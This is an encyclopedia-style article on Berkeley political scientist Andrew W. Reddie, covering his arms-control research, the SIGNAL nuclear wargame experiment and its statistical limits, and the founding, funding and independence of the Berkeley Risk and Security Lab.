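# Andrew W. Reddie: career, research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

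## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Andrew W. Reddie is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group on military technology and international security. Reddie studies how technology changes the way rival states deal with one another, focusing on nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and the governance of artificial intelligence. Specialists know Reddie mostly for work with several colleagues that turned the wargame, which Prussian officers already used for training in the nineteenth century, into an experiment that other researchers can repeat.

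A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions with consequences inside a simulated conflict or crisis. Armed forces use wargames for teaching and training, and analysts use them to study problems that have no historical data. In *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, Reddie (2024) asks, "How do you study a phenomenon that has yet to occur?" One way is the experimental wargame, which researchers play many times under controlled conditions, varying one feature to measure its effect. Researchers could also survey many people about an imaginary crisis, but a survey respondent has "no skin in the game", as Reddie says in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game* (2019), whereas a player stands to win or lose.

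Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or escalate. It requires that a first strike bring little advantage and that the victim keep enough weapons to retaliate.

Tailored nuclear weapons are designed for particular effects, such as a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Strategists disagree about how they affect the nuclear threshold, the point at which a conventional conflict becomes nuclear. Some think a small weapon deters better in a regional war because the threat to use it is more believable. Others think leaders would use it sooner, and that a state under attack might not be able to tell a small warhead from a large one. Lakkaraju and Reddie (2019), in *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, listed the arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Reddie helped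 build the online game SIGNAL, which began as an attempt to get evidence on this question.

### Education and dissertation

Reddie has a BA and an MA from Berkeley, an MPhil in International Relations from Oxford and a PhD from Berkeley. *Andrew Reddie*, a profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), lists these degrees but gives a date only for the PhD, 2019.

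Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, is about arms control. Berkeley's repository has it with the subtitle "Institutional Design, Compliance, and Arms Control", while the American Political Science Association listed it among the doctorates of 2019 as "The Design and Effect of Arms Control Agreements". Governments have often tried to regulate, limit or ban military technologies. Their agreements differ widely in design and in how well members kept them, and Reddie argued that existing theory could not explain the differences. Reddie built the Arms Control Design Dataset to study these agreements. Four statistical chapters examine how compliance relates to four choices that negotiators make: the type of agreement, which states to admit, the type of verification, and whether to include a sunset provision, which ends the agreement on a set date.

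Research of this kind is difficult because negotiators choose a treaty's terms knowing how far they trust the other side. If treaties with intrusive inspections have better compliance, the inspections may be the cause, or perhaps only states that already meant to comply were willing to let inspectors in. Statistical controls only partly solve this problem. An experimental wargame avoids it because the researcher randomly assigns players to conditions, though wargames have other problems.

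States that arm each other's enemies and steal each other's technology still agree to give up weapons that might help them win a war. In *Nuclear Risk in an Era of Strategic Competition*, Reddie (2024) attributes this to strategic benefit more than to moral concern, and distinguishes two forms of arms control. In cooperative arms control, each side sees that its own build-up frightens the other into building up too, and both accept limits to escape the arms race. In competitive arms control, a term Reddie credits to the historian John Maurer, a government negotiates to gain an edge, and may even develop a weapon mainly to trade it away.

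Reddie defines arms control broadly. His definition does not require inspections or any other check on compliance, so the same lecture covers a church council's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians and the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Researchers are still studying how negotiators design these checks. In September 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, scored 31 agreements on six features of verification, including how much access inspectors get and whether they are independent of the parties, to find out whether governments write stronger checks for more dangerous weapons.

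### Posts

As a doctoral student, Reddie already had affiliations outside political science. His author page from those years on Defense One, a US defence news site, lists Berkeley's Department of Nuclear Engineering, its Goldman School of Public Policy, its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium. He was also deputy director of the Nuclear Policy Working Group, a multidisciplinary team of scholars working on nuclear security policy.

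The consortium and the working group largely explain how Reddie, a political scientist, came to work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that produces the country's warheads, set up the consortium. Its purposes, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, are to support nonproliferation through research and to train more people, and it pursues both by linking universities with the national laboratories. Bethany Goldblum, a Berkeley nuclear engineer, was the consortium's executive director and had also founded the working group, according to IGCC's *Bethany Goldblum*. She directed the working group too, so Reddie was deputy to someone whose other job was to connect universities with the laboratories.

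The Project on Nuclear Gaming, the group that built SIGNAL, drew on those ties. According to the project's own description, Berkeley led it with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Sandia National Laboratories contributed experience with serious games (games built for research or training), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory contributed knowledge of weapons effects. Both laboratories also hosted student interns.

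Reddie was a postdoctoral research fellow at Berkeley in April 2021, according to *Is Arms Control Over?* (2021), Reddie's policy brief on what was left of arms control after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed and the US withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty. Reddie also held a post at Berkeley's School of Information. Its dates are uncertain, but Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, an article on results published in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2023, describes Reddie as "a cybersecurity professor at Berkeley". By early 2024 Reddie's lecture slides carried the name of the Goldman School, and that May Lawfare's *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (2024) gave Reddie's title as associate research professor of public policy.

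Reddie still held that post in July 2026, when IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026) included Reddie among its speakers. The same programme lists faculty leadership roles at Berkeley's Center for Security in Politics, the Berkeley APEC Study Center and the Disaster Resilience Network, which spans the University of California, as well as non-resident fellowships at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research and Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. Tech Policy Press' *Andrew W. Reddie*, an undated author page, names Reddie as founder and faculty director of the Berkeley lab. The lab's podcast episode *Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Year-long Cyber Threat Map* (2026), about a report of June 3, 2026, also introduced Reddie as faculty director.

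### Collaborators

Goldblum, who contributed the physics expertise, works on neutron detection and nuclear data as well as weapons policy. By July 2026 she was an associate professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and director of the consortium, which at that time linked nine universities and six national laboratories. She and Reddie co-wrote the 2023 article on SIGNAL's results.

The game-building expertise came largely from Kiran Lakkaraju and Jason Reinhardt at Sandia National Laboratories. According to Sandia slides, the laboratory's earlier work included serious games for homeland security and research with human subjects. Reinhardt and Lakkaraju (2019) covered deterrence theory, ways of modelling deterrence and the use of games to study it, roughly the mixture needed for SIGNAL. Both later wrote with Reddie and Goldblum on how to design wargames that yield usable data.

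Michael Nacht had worked on these questions in government, as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs. Founders Pledge, the charity that provided the lab's seed money, lists Nacht among the lab's faculty directors in its recommendation, *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. Vinod Aggarwal, a political economist, worked with Reddie on what governments should do about the companies that make and buy computer security.

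### An industrial policy for cybersecurity

In an opinion piece for Defense One, Aggarwal and Reddie argued that the United States needed an industrial policy for cybersecurity because companies and public agencies were constantly being attacked. Industrial policy is government action to build up a chosen sector, for instance through subsidies, research money or public purchasing.

Aggarwal and Reddie's *Comparative industrial policy and cybersecurity* (2018) bases the academic version of the case on market failure. In the textbook account, a company that pays for good security bears the whole cost, but some of the benefit goes to customers, suppliers and strangers whose machines an infected network would have attacked. Companies therefore buy less protection than would be best for the country as a whole. Aggarwal and Reddie traced the shortfall to three types of firm: those that sell cybersecurity,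 the large technology companies, and "internet-adjacent" firms. They reviewed what the US government was already doing about each type, found substantial public investment, and expected more. In a companion paper, Aggarwal and Reddie (2018) set up a comparison with China, Taiwan, Japan and Europe.

Aggarwal and Reddie's own finding that well-established IT firms have a privileged lobbying role in the United States is grounds for an objection. Firms with that sort of access can steer public money and rules towards themselves, and the gap in security may remain. *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, defends industrial policy in general terms, arguing that government should leave most of the economy to the market and intervene only in a few strategic sectors. That is a fair answer to someone who opposes all intervention, but it does much less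 to address the worry about lobbying, which calls for evidence that particular measures have reduced successful attacks. The Internet Security Alliance's *Cybersecurity Needs to be Treated as a National Defense Issue* asserts that no such evidence exists for compliance rules, though the alliance represents industry and its complaint does not cover subsidies or research funding.

### The hypersonic "arms race"

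In *Hypersonic Missiles*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reddie (2020) argued that Russia's deployment of its first nuclear-capable hypersonic missile system changed very little. The article appeared three weeks after Vladimir Putin marked the deployment on December 24, 2019 and said that other countries were trying to catch up.

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Some are gliders released from rockets, and others are cruise missiles with their own engines. Reddie considers the manoeuvring more important than the speed because it helps a missile get past defences built to intercept missiles on a predictable arc. But only the United States had deployed such defences in significant numbers. It had aimed them at North Korea and Iran, their test record was mixed, and Russia's large arsenal could already get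 through. The United States was therefore as vulnerable to a Russian attack in January 2020 as it had been in November 2019, and deterrence between the two countries, which rests on mutual vulnerability, had not changed. Reddie added that anyone who thinks missile defence is destabilising should accept that hypersonic missiles may help stability, since they reinforce that vulnerability.

In response to the charge that Washington had fallen behind, Reddie accepted that Russia and China led in successful tests, but thought the United States lacked one of their reasons for building the weapons. They were hedging against future improvements in American defences, while American missiles had no comparable defences to overcome. The US programmes were for conventional warheads, which need greater accuracy, and this may explain some of the delay. Reddie added that the United States had often declined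 to match a rival weapon for weapon. In the 1950s, for example, Eisenhower answered larger Russian conventional forces in Europe with battlefield nuclear weapons.

In Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*, physicists agree that the weapons are not revolutionary but are more worried about the consequences. They argue that the widespread belief in a game-changing weapon has itself raised tensions, driven a new arms race and made conflict more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Hypersonic Weapons* (2021) records a related argument that the missiles could make nuclear-armed states fear a disarming attack.

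Reddie concedes part of this in his article, warning that hypersonic missiles in regional settings could cause inadvertent escalation and that a state under attack might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. He also wrote the article to correct the mistaken belief, which is a partial reply, but he addressed it to Washington. Officials in Moscow or Beijing who fear for their own launchers would take little comfort from hearing that the United States is not really behind.

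Founders Pledge later counted the article in the lab's favour as a sign that its researchers would criticise government programmes. By 2024 Reddie had also suggested that a government might build hypersonic weapons as a bargaining chip for later negotiations, a motive the 2020 article does not discuss.

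## The SIGNAL nuclear wargame and the dispute over its evidence

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers who want to know how one might begin have no cases to study. Computer models can simulate one, but their designers must assume how people would behave, which is what researchers want to find out. Governments have mostly relied on seminar wargames, in which a few officials talk through a scenario. In *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science* in December 2018, Reddie, Goldblum and four colleagues argued that cheap game-building software and cloud computing would let researchers run the same wargame with very large numbers of people and analyse the results statistically.

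Goldblum and Reddie (2023) explain in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that seminar games are hard to learn from because they are usually played only once. If an official playing through a crisis fires a nuclear weapon, the cause may be the weapons in the scenario, that player's temperament, or a ruling by the white cell, the staff who take in players' orders and decide what happens next. To identify the cause, other groups must play the same game without the feature of interest. A single play shows one possible future without indicating how likely it is.

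SIGNAL was the team's first attempt to do better. The Carnegie grant provided $500,000 over two years, according to Reddie's slides *Experimental Gaming* (2019), and the National Nuclear Security Administration also supported the work. *Bringing out the science of wargames* (Vu, 2019) reports that Berkeley students had a prototype of the online version in four months. The public could play from May 2019, at first on two afternoons a week.

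### How a round works

SIGNAL stands for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. Three countries, Green, Purple and Orange, share a map of hexagons with some small grey states, each of which holds a natural resource. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but gets better starting resources and a bonus point to compensate. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules.

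Each round starts with a signalling phase, in which all three players move at once. They put up to twelve tokens on hexes where they might act later, and lay up to eight action cards face down. Rivals can see from the back of a card only whether it is for infrastructure, a conventional attack or a nuclear one. Players pay to lay a card even if they never use it, so threats cost them money. They have more tokens than cards, so they can bluff. Players bargain throughout and can agree on trades, alliances or a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

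In the action phase, the players take turns. If Green has a token on a Purple hex and a nuclear card on the table, it can match the two and pay a further cost to strike, use the token for a milder action, or pass. If Green strikes, Purple can't respond until its own turn. The phase ends when all three players pass in the same rotation.

During upkeep, players collect income, give up any infrastructure whose population they cannot feed, and work out their scores. They score by controlling valuable infrastructure, controlling resources, and losing as little home territory as possible. Each score depends on how the other two players are doing. The player with the highest score after five rounds wins.

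Early players of the board version seemed to take the signalling seriously. Sandia Lab News' *CALLING GAMERS* describes them building up weapons, asking each other across the table whether they really wanted to do this, and then withdrawing signals and turning to trade.

The countries have colours instead of names because players who think they are playing Russia or China tend to act out a caricature of that country. Even an unlabelled map can have this effect. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recall in *Wargames as Data* that players treated a large country at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. The designers therefore made the map as unlike the real world as they could and avoided the colour red.

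Reddie also advises against heavy use of dice. He told Lawfare that dice can make a game more fun, but they separate what a player wants to do from what the researcher records. SIGNAL still leaves a little to chance. In the board game, two dice decide whether a conventional attack succeeds, while the online version uses stated odds. A random pattern determines which extra hexes a high-yield nuclear weapon destroys.

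SIGNAL's designers built in no penalty for using nuclear weapons, because a penalty would have skewed the behaviour they wanted to observe. Any taboo had to come from the players. A nuclear card also costs about as much as a conventional one, and a high-yield strike always hits its target while a conventional attack may not. These rules make nuclear weapons rather attractive, so the share of SIGNAL games that turn nuclear is no guide to how often real crises would. Only the difference between two versions of the game can be informative.

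### The experiment

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared two versions of SIGNAL. The *Journal of Peace Research* published the article online in 2022 and in print the next year. In 209 control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, which permanently destroy six hexes. In another 216 games, they also had tailored weapons: a low-yield weapon that destroys one hex, and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables infrastructure. The players came from a convenience sample, a Berkeley social science laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Games counted only if they lasted at least three full rounds with nobody leaving.

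The analysis uses logistic regression, which works with odds. If players use nuclear weapons in a share p of games, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the simplest model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

where x is 0 for a control game and 1 for a game with tailored weapons. The constant b₀ is the log odds of nuclear use in control games, and b₁ is the change when tailored weapons are available. Reddie and Goldblum estimate b₀ at 0.981. That means odds of 2.67 to 1, so about 73% of control games had nuclear use. Their estimate of b₁ is 0.021, which multiplies the odds by 1.02 and leaves the share at 73%.

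The standard error on the 0.021 estimate is 0.218, about ten times the estimate itself. A 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.67 to 1.57. If the control share is 73%, the share with tailored weapons could be anywhere from 64% to 81%. The experiment found no effect, but quite large effects in either direction remain possible. Goldblum similarly told Popular Science that "we really can't say much and need more data".

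Players know the game ends after five rounds, so they can fire in the last one without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without each game's final round, the coefficient rose to 0.214 (standard error 0.202). The corresponding shares were 61% of control games and 66% of games with tailored weapons. The final round may hide a real effect, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. By a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require roughly 1,450 games in each condition, about seven times what they had. When the game launched, Reddie had told Vu that the online format could collect data from thousands of games.

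In 2019 slides, Reddie reported a first batch of 46 games in which tailored weapons made nuclear use significantly more likely. The coefficients correspond to a rise in nuclear use from 58% of games to 88%. Reddie marked the figures as preliminary, and the effect disappeared in the full dataset of 425 games. Most wargames are played fewer than 46 times, so this change supports the team's argument about small samples better than anything in the final results does.

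### The survey

Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey experiment modelled on situations from the game. Respondents advised a fictional leader on an adversary's plan for a nearby military base, then on a cyber attack of unknown origin, then on a nuclear threat. As in the game, either both sides had only high-yield weapons or both also had tailored ones, but the survey result was very different from the game's.

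| Outcome | High-yield only | Tailored added | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | 0.021 (0.218) | 1.02 (0.67 to 1.57) |
| Game: any nuclear use, last round left out | 61% | 66% | 0.214 (0.202) | 1.24 (0.83 to 1.84) |
| Game: high-yield use | 71% | 69% | −0.110 (0.212) | 0.90 (0.59 to 1.36) |
| Survey: any nuclear use recommended | 33% | 64% | 1.316 (0.293) | 3.73 (2.10 to 6.62) |
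| Survey: high-yield use recommended | 33% | 20% | −0.652 (0.322) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.98) |

The main survey coefficient is printed as 1.136 in the article's text but as 1.316 in its table, and the second figure fits the table's other numbers. The slip probably explains the article's statement that respondents with tailored weapons were about three times as likely to choose nuclear use, because a coefficient of 1.136 gives an odds ratio of about three. The correct coefficient gives an odds ratio of 3.7. Neither ratio shows how many times as likely respondents were to choose nuclear use, because both compare odds rather than probabilities. The share of respondents recommending it roughly doubled.

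The intervals for nuclear use in the game and in the survey do not overlap, so the game's lower precision alone does not explain the difference. However, the two measure somewhat different things. The survey records one person's advice, while the game records whether either of two nuclear-armed players used nuclear weapons at any point in an hour of play. Survey respondents also have nothing at stake.

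The survey design may also have inflated the result. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options, so someone ticking boxes carelessly would be more likely to choose a nuclear one. Reddie and Goldblum partly address this by looking at how respondents ranked their recommendations. The effect shrinks when only higher-ranked recommendations are counted, and it is no longer significant for the top recommendation, with about 9% choosing nuclear use in one group and 15% in the other. They conclude that people may prefer other measures, but that tailored weapons put nuclear use "squarely on the table".

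Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the results from both methods offer "limited support" for the view that tailored weapons make crossing the nuclear threshold more likely. The evidence would not justify a much stronger claim, and nearly all of the support comes from the survey. The survey also provides nearly all of the support for their other finding, that people use low-yield weapons as a substitute for high-yield ones. The drop in high-yield use is significant in the survey but tiny in the game.

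The experiment also leaves out much of the policy debate. Both nuclear players always had the same arsenal, so it cannot show what happens when only one side adds tailored weapons. It also hardly tests whether a state under attack might mistake a small incoming warhead for a large one, because a SIGNAL player reveals exactly which weapon a card represents when using it, and the victim responds only afterwards. A null result in SIGNAL is therefore little evidence about the danger of such confusion.

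Reddie told Popular Science that the team wanted to prove experimental wargaming could work, and that the particular results were not the point. The team did reasonably well at this, running a controlled wargame hundreds of times. They also found that the choice of method can change the results, which should worry anyone relying on surveys alone.

### The RAND objection

Researchers at RAND, the US research organisation that ran some of the best-known wargames of the Cold War, criticised the 2018 article in a letter to *Science*, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019). Among other objections, they argued that learning how states behave in a crisis requires players who know geopolitics, and that data from the general public will not help. A catalogue record for the letter lists Reddie and his five co-authors along with the RAND researchers on the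 same two pages, so *Science* seems to have printed a reply with it.

Some of what happened in the games supports RAND's position. Letchford and colleagues saw players who ignored the goals, provoked others for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random. Because players were randomly assigned to the two versions, this behavior should not create a false difference between them, but it adds noise that can hide a real one.

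RAND asserted that experts play differently. Reddie later responded in Popular Science, "I'm not necessarily sure that's wrong, right?" He added that it is "a testable theory" and that RAND had no data to show it was right. That is a fair response, but anyone who wants to apply results from Mechanical Turk workers to presidents and generals also needs a reason to think the results carry over.

The SIGNAL data allow a partial check of the effect of expertise, because players reported whether they had worked in national security. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences in nuclear use between games with more such players and games with fewer (coefficient per additional player 0.081, standard error 0.151). But each additional player with a security background raised the odds of high-yield weapon use by about 40%, a statistically significant result (coefficient 0.337, standard error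 0.149). Chance could explain this result, since the article tests several characteristics in several models, but it is some evidence against the idea that expertise makes no difference.

The article's analysis of individual players adds less than it appears to. For overall nuclear use, the coefficient and constant are identical to those for whole games, and the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is exactly double. Either both nuclear players fired in every game where anyone did, or each player's record shows the game's outcome, not the player's own action. The figures for who fired first do separate the players, and they show no significant difference for security work (0.062, standard error 0.214). Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to fire first, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Women were significantly less likely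 than men to fire first.

None of this tests RAND's claim directly. Working in national security is very different from advising a president, and the players with national security experience were not playing as part of a government. More importantly, the models show only whether experts use nuclear weapons more or less in general, not whether tailored weapons affect experts differently from everyone else. A better test would give the same two versions of the game to a group of senior officials and a group of ordinary players. The team had planned something similar, with the board game for knowledgeable players and a seminar version for senior ones.

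Reddie has since moved some way towards RAND's position. In the 2024 Lawfare interview he was "fairly sympathetic" to the view that players should resemble the people who face the problem in their jobs. This is difficult in practice because no three-star general will play a hundred rounds of a game. He wants a compromise between a few games with experts and many with the public, but does not say what it should be. In lecture slides from the same year, he still lists the matter as an open question.

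### What makes a good wargame

Reddie advises wargame designers to start with the research question, settling which outcome they care about and what might change it before they think about maps and cards. A sponsor may ask for a game about the Baltic Sea, and designers will build one without anyone having said what they want to find out.

The designer must then balance three qualities, a trade-off Reddie worked out with Ruby Booth of Sandia. A game needs analytical utility, meaning that it can answer the question, and enough contextual realism for people to behave as they would outside it. It also has to be engaging, because bored players make careless decisions that render the data worthless. More of one quality tends to mean less of another. Having players choose rations and uniforms for thousands of soldiers would make the war more realistic, but they would probably stop playing. A very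 simple game gives clean data but may leave out the factors that drive the decision in real life.

Reddie and colleagues also apply this to other people's games. In the International Crisis War Game, experts act as a national security cabinet for three hours against an adversary whose moves the researchers have scripted. Every group faces the same opponent, which makes results easier to compare, but players cannot change the course of events and may care less as a result. In Island Intercept, people play the United States and China in a conflict over Taiwan, with an umpire and dice. It is livelier, but players may act out what they already believe about Beijing. SIGNAL has live opponents and fixed rules, but its abstract world is hard to get into, according to Popular Science.

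Reddie calls sponsorship bias the "most pernicious" flaw he has seen. Some sponsors have already made a decision and want a wargame to endorse it, and designers who depend on them may skew the game in its favor without being asked. A white cell makes this easier, since its members can steer the outcome during play. Reddie's remedy is to warn sponsors beforehand that they may not like the answer, and to publish game designs so that others can find the faults. Much of the field does neither, partly because governments classify the data and companies treat designs as property. The analysis is often poor as well. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, found that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed had not adequately worked out statistical significance or run enough control games.

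The National Nuclear Security Administration, which sponsored SIGNAL, had an interest in the results because it makes the warheads whose effects the game was meant to study. But the game had fixed rules, so there was no white cell of human umpires for a sponsor to pressure, and the team published the game manual, an account of its design choices and the data. Reddie and Goldblum also concluded that low-yield weapons may make nuclear use more likely, which is not a finding that a maker of such weapons would want.

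## The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Reddie launched the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in 2022. The Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives the year, but there is no exact founding date on record. Unlike SIGNAL, which depended on grants for a single project, the lab is a standing group with its own staff and public programmes. It held a workshop with OpenAI in February 2023. According to its mission statement, the lab aims to bring academic research on technology and security to policymakers and to serve as a shared resource for the Berkeley campus and others.

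### Funding

Founders Pledge gave $1.86 million to launch the lab because it wanted more research on military technologies that could cause a catastrophe, a subject it considered highly important and neglected. It also expected the lab to explore several ideas from Founders Pledge's own report on military AI. One was the danger of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Another was the use of confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps such as hotlines that reduce the risk of conflict caused by misperception.

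The new lab had no record of its own, so Founders Pledge looked at its members' earlier work. They had worked with the State Department's arms control bureau on how AI in nuclear command systems might affect stability, and with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on how confidence-building measures could apply to military uses of AI. They had also helped to build SIGNAL. After asking people in defence and national security about the proposal, Founders Pledge concluded that the lab was unusually well placed to influence policy. Founders Pledge was also funding training, since it expected the lab's alumni to find jobs in the US government, the national laboratories and leading technology companies.

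Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, was to join the lab's external advisory board to help keep it to its mission. The charity did not recommend funding beyond the $1.86 million, though it thought the lab could use significantly more in later years.

In September 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025), which had earlier paid for SIGNAL, approved $500,000 over two years as "core support" for the lab. Core support usually pays for a group's general running, but the lab will use this grant to set up a Carnegie Nuclear Security Initiative for research and for training new specialists, according to *University of California, Berkeley*, the foundation's list of its grants to the university.

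The lab's two donors now make some of their nuclear grants together. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists Founders Pledge as a core member of a funding consortium that Carnegie announced in 2025. None of the eight consortium grants announced in January 2026 went to the lab. Choosing grants jointly narrows the lab's funding base, which matters because its seed money came as a single commitment.

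### Structure and its changes

At launch the lab was part of the Center for Security in Politics and was affiliated with both the Goldman School of Public Policy and the School of Information. Reddie led it, with three colleagues as faculty directors. Janet Napolitano, who ran the center, had been US Secretary of Homeland Security and president of the University of California. Michael Nacht had served in the Pentagon. Chris Hoofnagle, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, had written on the law and policy of quantum technology.

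The center has apparently since become the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, though in September 2024 Reddie was still using the title of director of the Center for Security in Politics. Napolitano is the institute's founder and faculty director. The lab was part of the institute by April 2024, and the institute's staff list from that month gives Reddie's title as director for emerging technologies and cybersecurity. The list includes neither Nacht nor Hoofnagle, so their current role in the lab is uncertain.

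Napolitano still directed the institute in September 2025, according to the Commonwealth Club (2025), a San Francisco public forum. In March 2026 the university was looking for an executive director to run it day to day, supervise staff, help raise money and build relationships with government agencies, foundations and industry. UC Berkeley's job advertisement, *Executive Director, Institute for Security and Governance* (2026), offered $112,400 to $163,200.

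### Research and researchers

The lab sorts its research into three areas. One, Defense Analysis and Strategy, covers armed forces and their weapons. Its projects have included research on how officials are implementing AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and a wargame about how an adversary might split an alliance. Other projects deal with the bureaucratic politics of the Chinese military, undersea sensing, and the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads.

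A second area, Technology, Governance, and (Inter)national Security, covers arms control, cybersecurity norms and the governance and testing of AI. One project compares how states leave arms control agreements, following on from Reddie's dissertation on how well states keep them. The third area, Industrial Policy and Strategic Competition, covers how governments promote chosen industries, with projects on nuclear power, defence manufacturers and the role of commercial space companies in war.

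Leah Walker, the lab's assistant director in 2024, studies new defence technologies, strategic weapons and industrial policy. Jane Darby Menton, then a research scholar at the lab, wrote a doctoral thesis on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. In a 2023 article, Menton argued that both critics and defenders of the deal paid too little attention to its effect on Iran's nuclear capabilities.

Ritwik Gupta, an AI policy fellow at the institute, develops AI that analyzes satellite images to help disaster responders. He has also written about weapons in space. In a June 2023 article, he agreed with Reddie that hypersonic gliders alone pose little threat to strategic stability, but made an exception for gliders released from a fractional orbital bombardment system. Such a system sends a weapon partway around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. Gupta thinks this combination would be faster than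 an intercontinental missile and harder to track.

That September, Gupta and Reddie co-wrote a piece arguing that anti-satellite weapons will matter less as countries learn to launch replacement satellites quickly, because an attacker gains little from destroying a satellite its owner can soon replace. The argument is weaker where an attack leaves a cloud of debris, since the replacements may have to fly through it.

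Cameron Tracy, a senior research scholar, studies how people's expectations of a new weapon affect the way governments develop, regulate and use it. Tracy's recent work covers hypersonic missiles and nuclear disarmament. Tracy also does laboratory physics on materials under extreme heat, pressure and radiation. Daniel Kroth, a research scholar who directs the lab's Next Frontier Seminar, is also interested in perceptions of technology. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Kroth wrote that scholars have paid far more attention to the concrete effects of new technologies than to leaders' perceptions of them, although those perceptions determine what leaders buy and how they react in a crisis.

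Two other Carnegie grantees, Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton, were more sceptical in the same article. They saw little evidence that any nuclear-armed state had significantly changed its strategy because of the past decade's inventions. They saw mostly "claims and budgets", driven partly by corporate and military interests. This fits Tracy's and Kroth's work quite well, because a government can spend heavily on an expectation that turns out to be wrong. It is harder to reconcile with the lab's founding premise that emerging military technologies pose existential threats, and with the funding based on that premise.

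The institute credits the lab with 19 journal articles in 2023, which seems too high. Its list of publications for the whole institute has exactly 19 items dated that year, including a column by Napolitano in *The Hill*, a news story about Berkeley research, workshop proceedings and a book review. Much of the rest is commentary for policy readers, which suits a lab trying to reach policymakers. The lab's collection in the University of California's open-access repository has one publication, from 2026.

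### Training, podcasts and public events

The lab uses wargames in its teaching as well as its research. In December 2023 it ran two sessions at UNIDIR to introduce the UN to new ways of exploring a problem. The lab also trains US military and government security officials, and the institute planned to adapt those courses for Taiwan, with crisis exercises about natural disasters and geopolitical threats. Berkeley students in the Nuclear Policy Working Group spent the 2023–24 academic year compiling an encyclopedia of arms control agreements. In summer 2025 the lab added a bootcamp on AI red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses.

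Arms control was a priority for the lab in 2023. That October it held a workshop on the future of arms control, followed by a public talk with Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who led the State Department's arms control bureau. The talk with Stewart was one of nine free talks on the lab's Eventbrite page, where the listings run to April 2025. Others covered attacks on machine learning systems, the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal and the role of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first nuclear weapons.

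Reddie hosted the first season of the lab's podcast, *The Risk Calculus*, which had five episodes on wargaming. The guests included Goldblum, Jackie Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution and Ellie Bartels of RAND, where the SIGNAL team's critics had worked. A second podcast, the *BRSL Weekly Brief*, began in 2026 and follows the news. It has covered the Iran war, European rearmament and an alleged scheme to smuggle chips. Despite its name, it isn't weekly, and four episodes came out in the nine weeks or so after April 7. Sarah Shoker, a senior research scholar at the lab, presents some of the episodes on AI, including one on a deal between Google and the Pentagon.

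Reddie also advises other organisations' projects. He served as senior adviser on *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists' global risk programme, and on related activities.

### How independent is the lab?

Founders Pledge argued that the lab would be willing to criticise government programmes, and that this gave it an advantage over federally funded research and development centres. These centres, which include the national laboratories, do research for the government under long-term agreements. The argument is plausible because an agency that funds a centre can choose its questions and decline to renew the agreement if it dislikes the answers. A lab funded by private grants has more freedom to choose its subjects, and no single agency can close it by withdrawing a contract.

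Founders Pledge's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It cited Reddie's article on the hypersonic "arms race", which came out in January 2020, about two years before the lab existed. At the time, Reddie was working on SIGNAL, partly with money from the National Nuclear Security Administration. He was therefore willing to criticise government policy while taking government money, so the article is no evidence that private funding made such criticism possible.

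Private donors have aims too. Founders Pledge expected the lab to work on ideas from its report and arranged a seat on the advisory board for its researcher. Carnegie's money was tied to a nuclear programme. Both donors are open about these aims, and neither sells weapons or AI. Still, a researcher who concluded that the threat from emerging technology was overstated would be questioning the reason for the seed grant.

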